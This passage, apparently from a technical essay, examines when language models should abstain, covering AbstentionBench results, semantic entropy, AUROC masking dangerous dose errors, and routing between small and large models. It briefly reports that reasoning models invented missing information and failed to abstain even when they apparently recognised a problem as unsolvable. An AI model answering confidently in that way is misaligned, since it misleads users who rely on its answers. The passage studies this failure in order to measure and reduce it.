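A model should abstain from some questions no matter how much it knows. If a user gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, no model can answer without the dog's weight. Escalation would only add cost, so the program should ask the user for the weight.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain, including questions with missing information, false premises and no known answer. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. A judge model classified each response as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

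Recall was almost perfect on a set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but near zero for some models on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing information. Average recall differed little between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. A larger model may therefore answer an unanswerable question as readily as a small one, and escalating the question could make the false answer more persuasive.

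Training for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average in the two pairs of models that Kirichenko and colleagues compared. When they removed information needed to solve some mathematics questions, the reasoning models often invented it. The models' reasoning expressed more uncertainty than their final answers. Allowing longer reasoning improved accuracy on answerable questions but generally made abstention worse.

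These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer results are more mixed. In *DeclineCraft*, without retrieved text, Qwen3 8B's correct abstention rate was about the same with and without reasoning. With text from a single search, reasoning raised the rate from 35% to 63%.

AbstentionBench measures what models write, so it doesn't show whether log-probability or semantic entropy would have flagged the same questions. Semantic entropy may miss some of them. If a question omits a dog's weight, for example, and the model fills in the same weight in every sample, its answers will agree and semantic entropy will be low.

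### Dangerous errors in a good average

AUROC gives every error equal weight, so a few serious ones hardly affect it. Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions, of which 20 concern drug doses. The small model gets 10 of the dose questions wrong and is more confident in these errors than in any right answer. It also gets 280 other questions wrong, and the AUROC for those errors is 0.80. The overall AUROC is then

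(280 × 0.80 + 10 × 0) / 290 = 0.77

The loss of 0.03 is about the size of the margin of sampling error on a test of this length. But a router that keeps the most confident 60% of answers would return all 10 wrong doses, and at least half of the dose answers it kept would be wrong.

Reviewing escalated questions won't find the wrong answers that the program keeps, so the owner also has to grade a random sample of kept answers. Without that sample, the service may appear to be improving if the small model becomes more overconfident, because the program will escalate fewer questions.

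*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that a system that can decline cases is usually described by its coverage (the share of cases it accepts) and its error rate on those cases. When another model handles the declined cases, the whole system's final output matters too. For high-stakes use, an evaluation should break these figures down further.

| What to report | Problem it can reveal |
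|---|---|
| Share of answers kept and their error rate, by domain and language | A dangerous subject or a poorly served language |
| Error rate among the most confident answers | Errors that a stricter threshold would not catch |
| Number of graded answers and an upper bound on each error rate | A low error rate that could be luck |
| Escalated questions that the large model corrected, made worse or also got wrong | Escalation that adds cost or harm without better answers |
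| Right answers that the program withheld | Too much abstention |
| Abstention rates at several penalties and with different wording | Abstention that does not respond to the stakes |

The fourth row should count the questions that both models get wrong. Pishehvar and colleagues call an escalation wasted if the small model was already right, which was true of 13.5% of escalations at their most accurate setting. This measure leaves out the escalated problems that both models got wrong, which were far more common.

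Breaking results down by domain requires sampling each domain separately. With the error bound from the previous section, an owner needs to grade at least 59 answers from a domain, and find no errors, to show that its error rate is below 5%. If only 2% of the answers the program keeps concern drug doses, a random sample would need about 3,000 answers to include 59 of them. Grading only dose answers until there are 59 takes much less work.

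### Knowledge of limits or knowledge of difficulty

Some evidence suggests that small models have usable knowledge of their own limits. On GSM8K, semantic entropy detected the small model's errors much better than the number of solution steps did. Arora and colleagues' models learned to decline problems without labels indicating which ones were too hard. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally recognise an unsolvable problem and still fail to abstain. On this reading, the knowledge exists, and the difficulty is getting a model to act on it.

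These signals may instead mostly track how hard a question is for any model. On synthetic arithmetic, semantic entropy detected errors no better than a difficulty score based on the question's wording. Moon tested this explanation by training OLMo 3 7B to abstain at stated thresholds. The trained model was no better at choosing which questions to answer than a policy based on other models' accuracy, or than a copy trained on another model's labels. Moon concludes that it had learned which questions are difficult, not which ones it could answer itself. But when Moon repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own labels worked slightly better than another model's. That test used one training run and 500 questions.

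Both kinds of knowledge probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the model and the task. General difficulty matters more for choosing between escalating and abstaining, because it also affects the large model. A program could use the small model's confidence to decide whether to keep an answer, and a separate estimate of difficulty to decide whether to call the large model.

Pishehvar and colleagues describe a trained probe that uses the activations of a Gemma-3 model with 270 million parameters to predict which errors a 4-billion-parameter model would fix. Combining the probe with semantic entropy raised the AUROC for fixable errors on synthetic arithmetic from 0.733 to 0.895. However, the test set had only 26 problems, and they seem to have used it to compare successive versions of the method. The router's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 61.5%, a difference of one problem.
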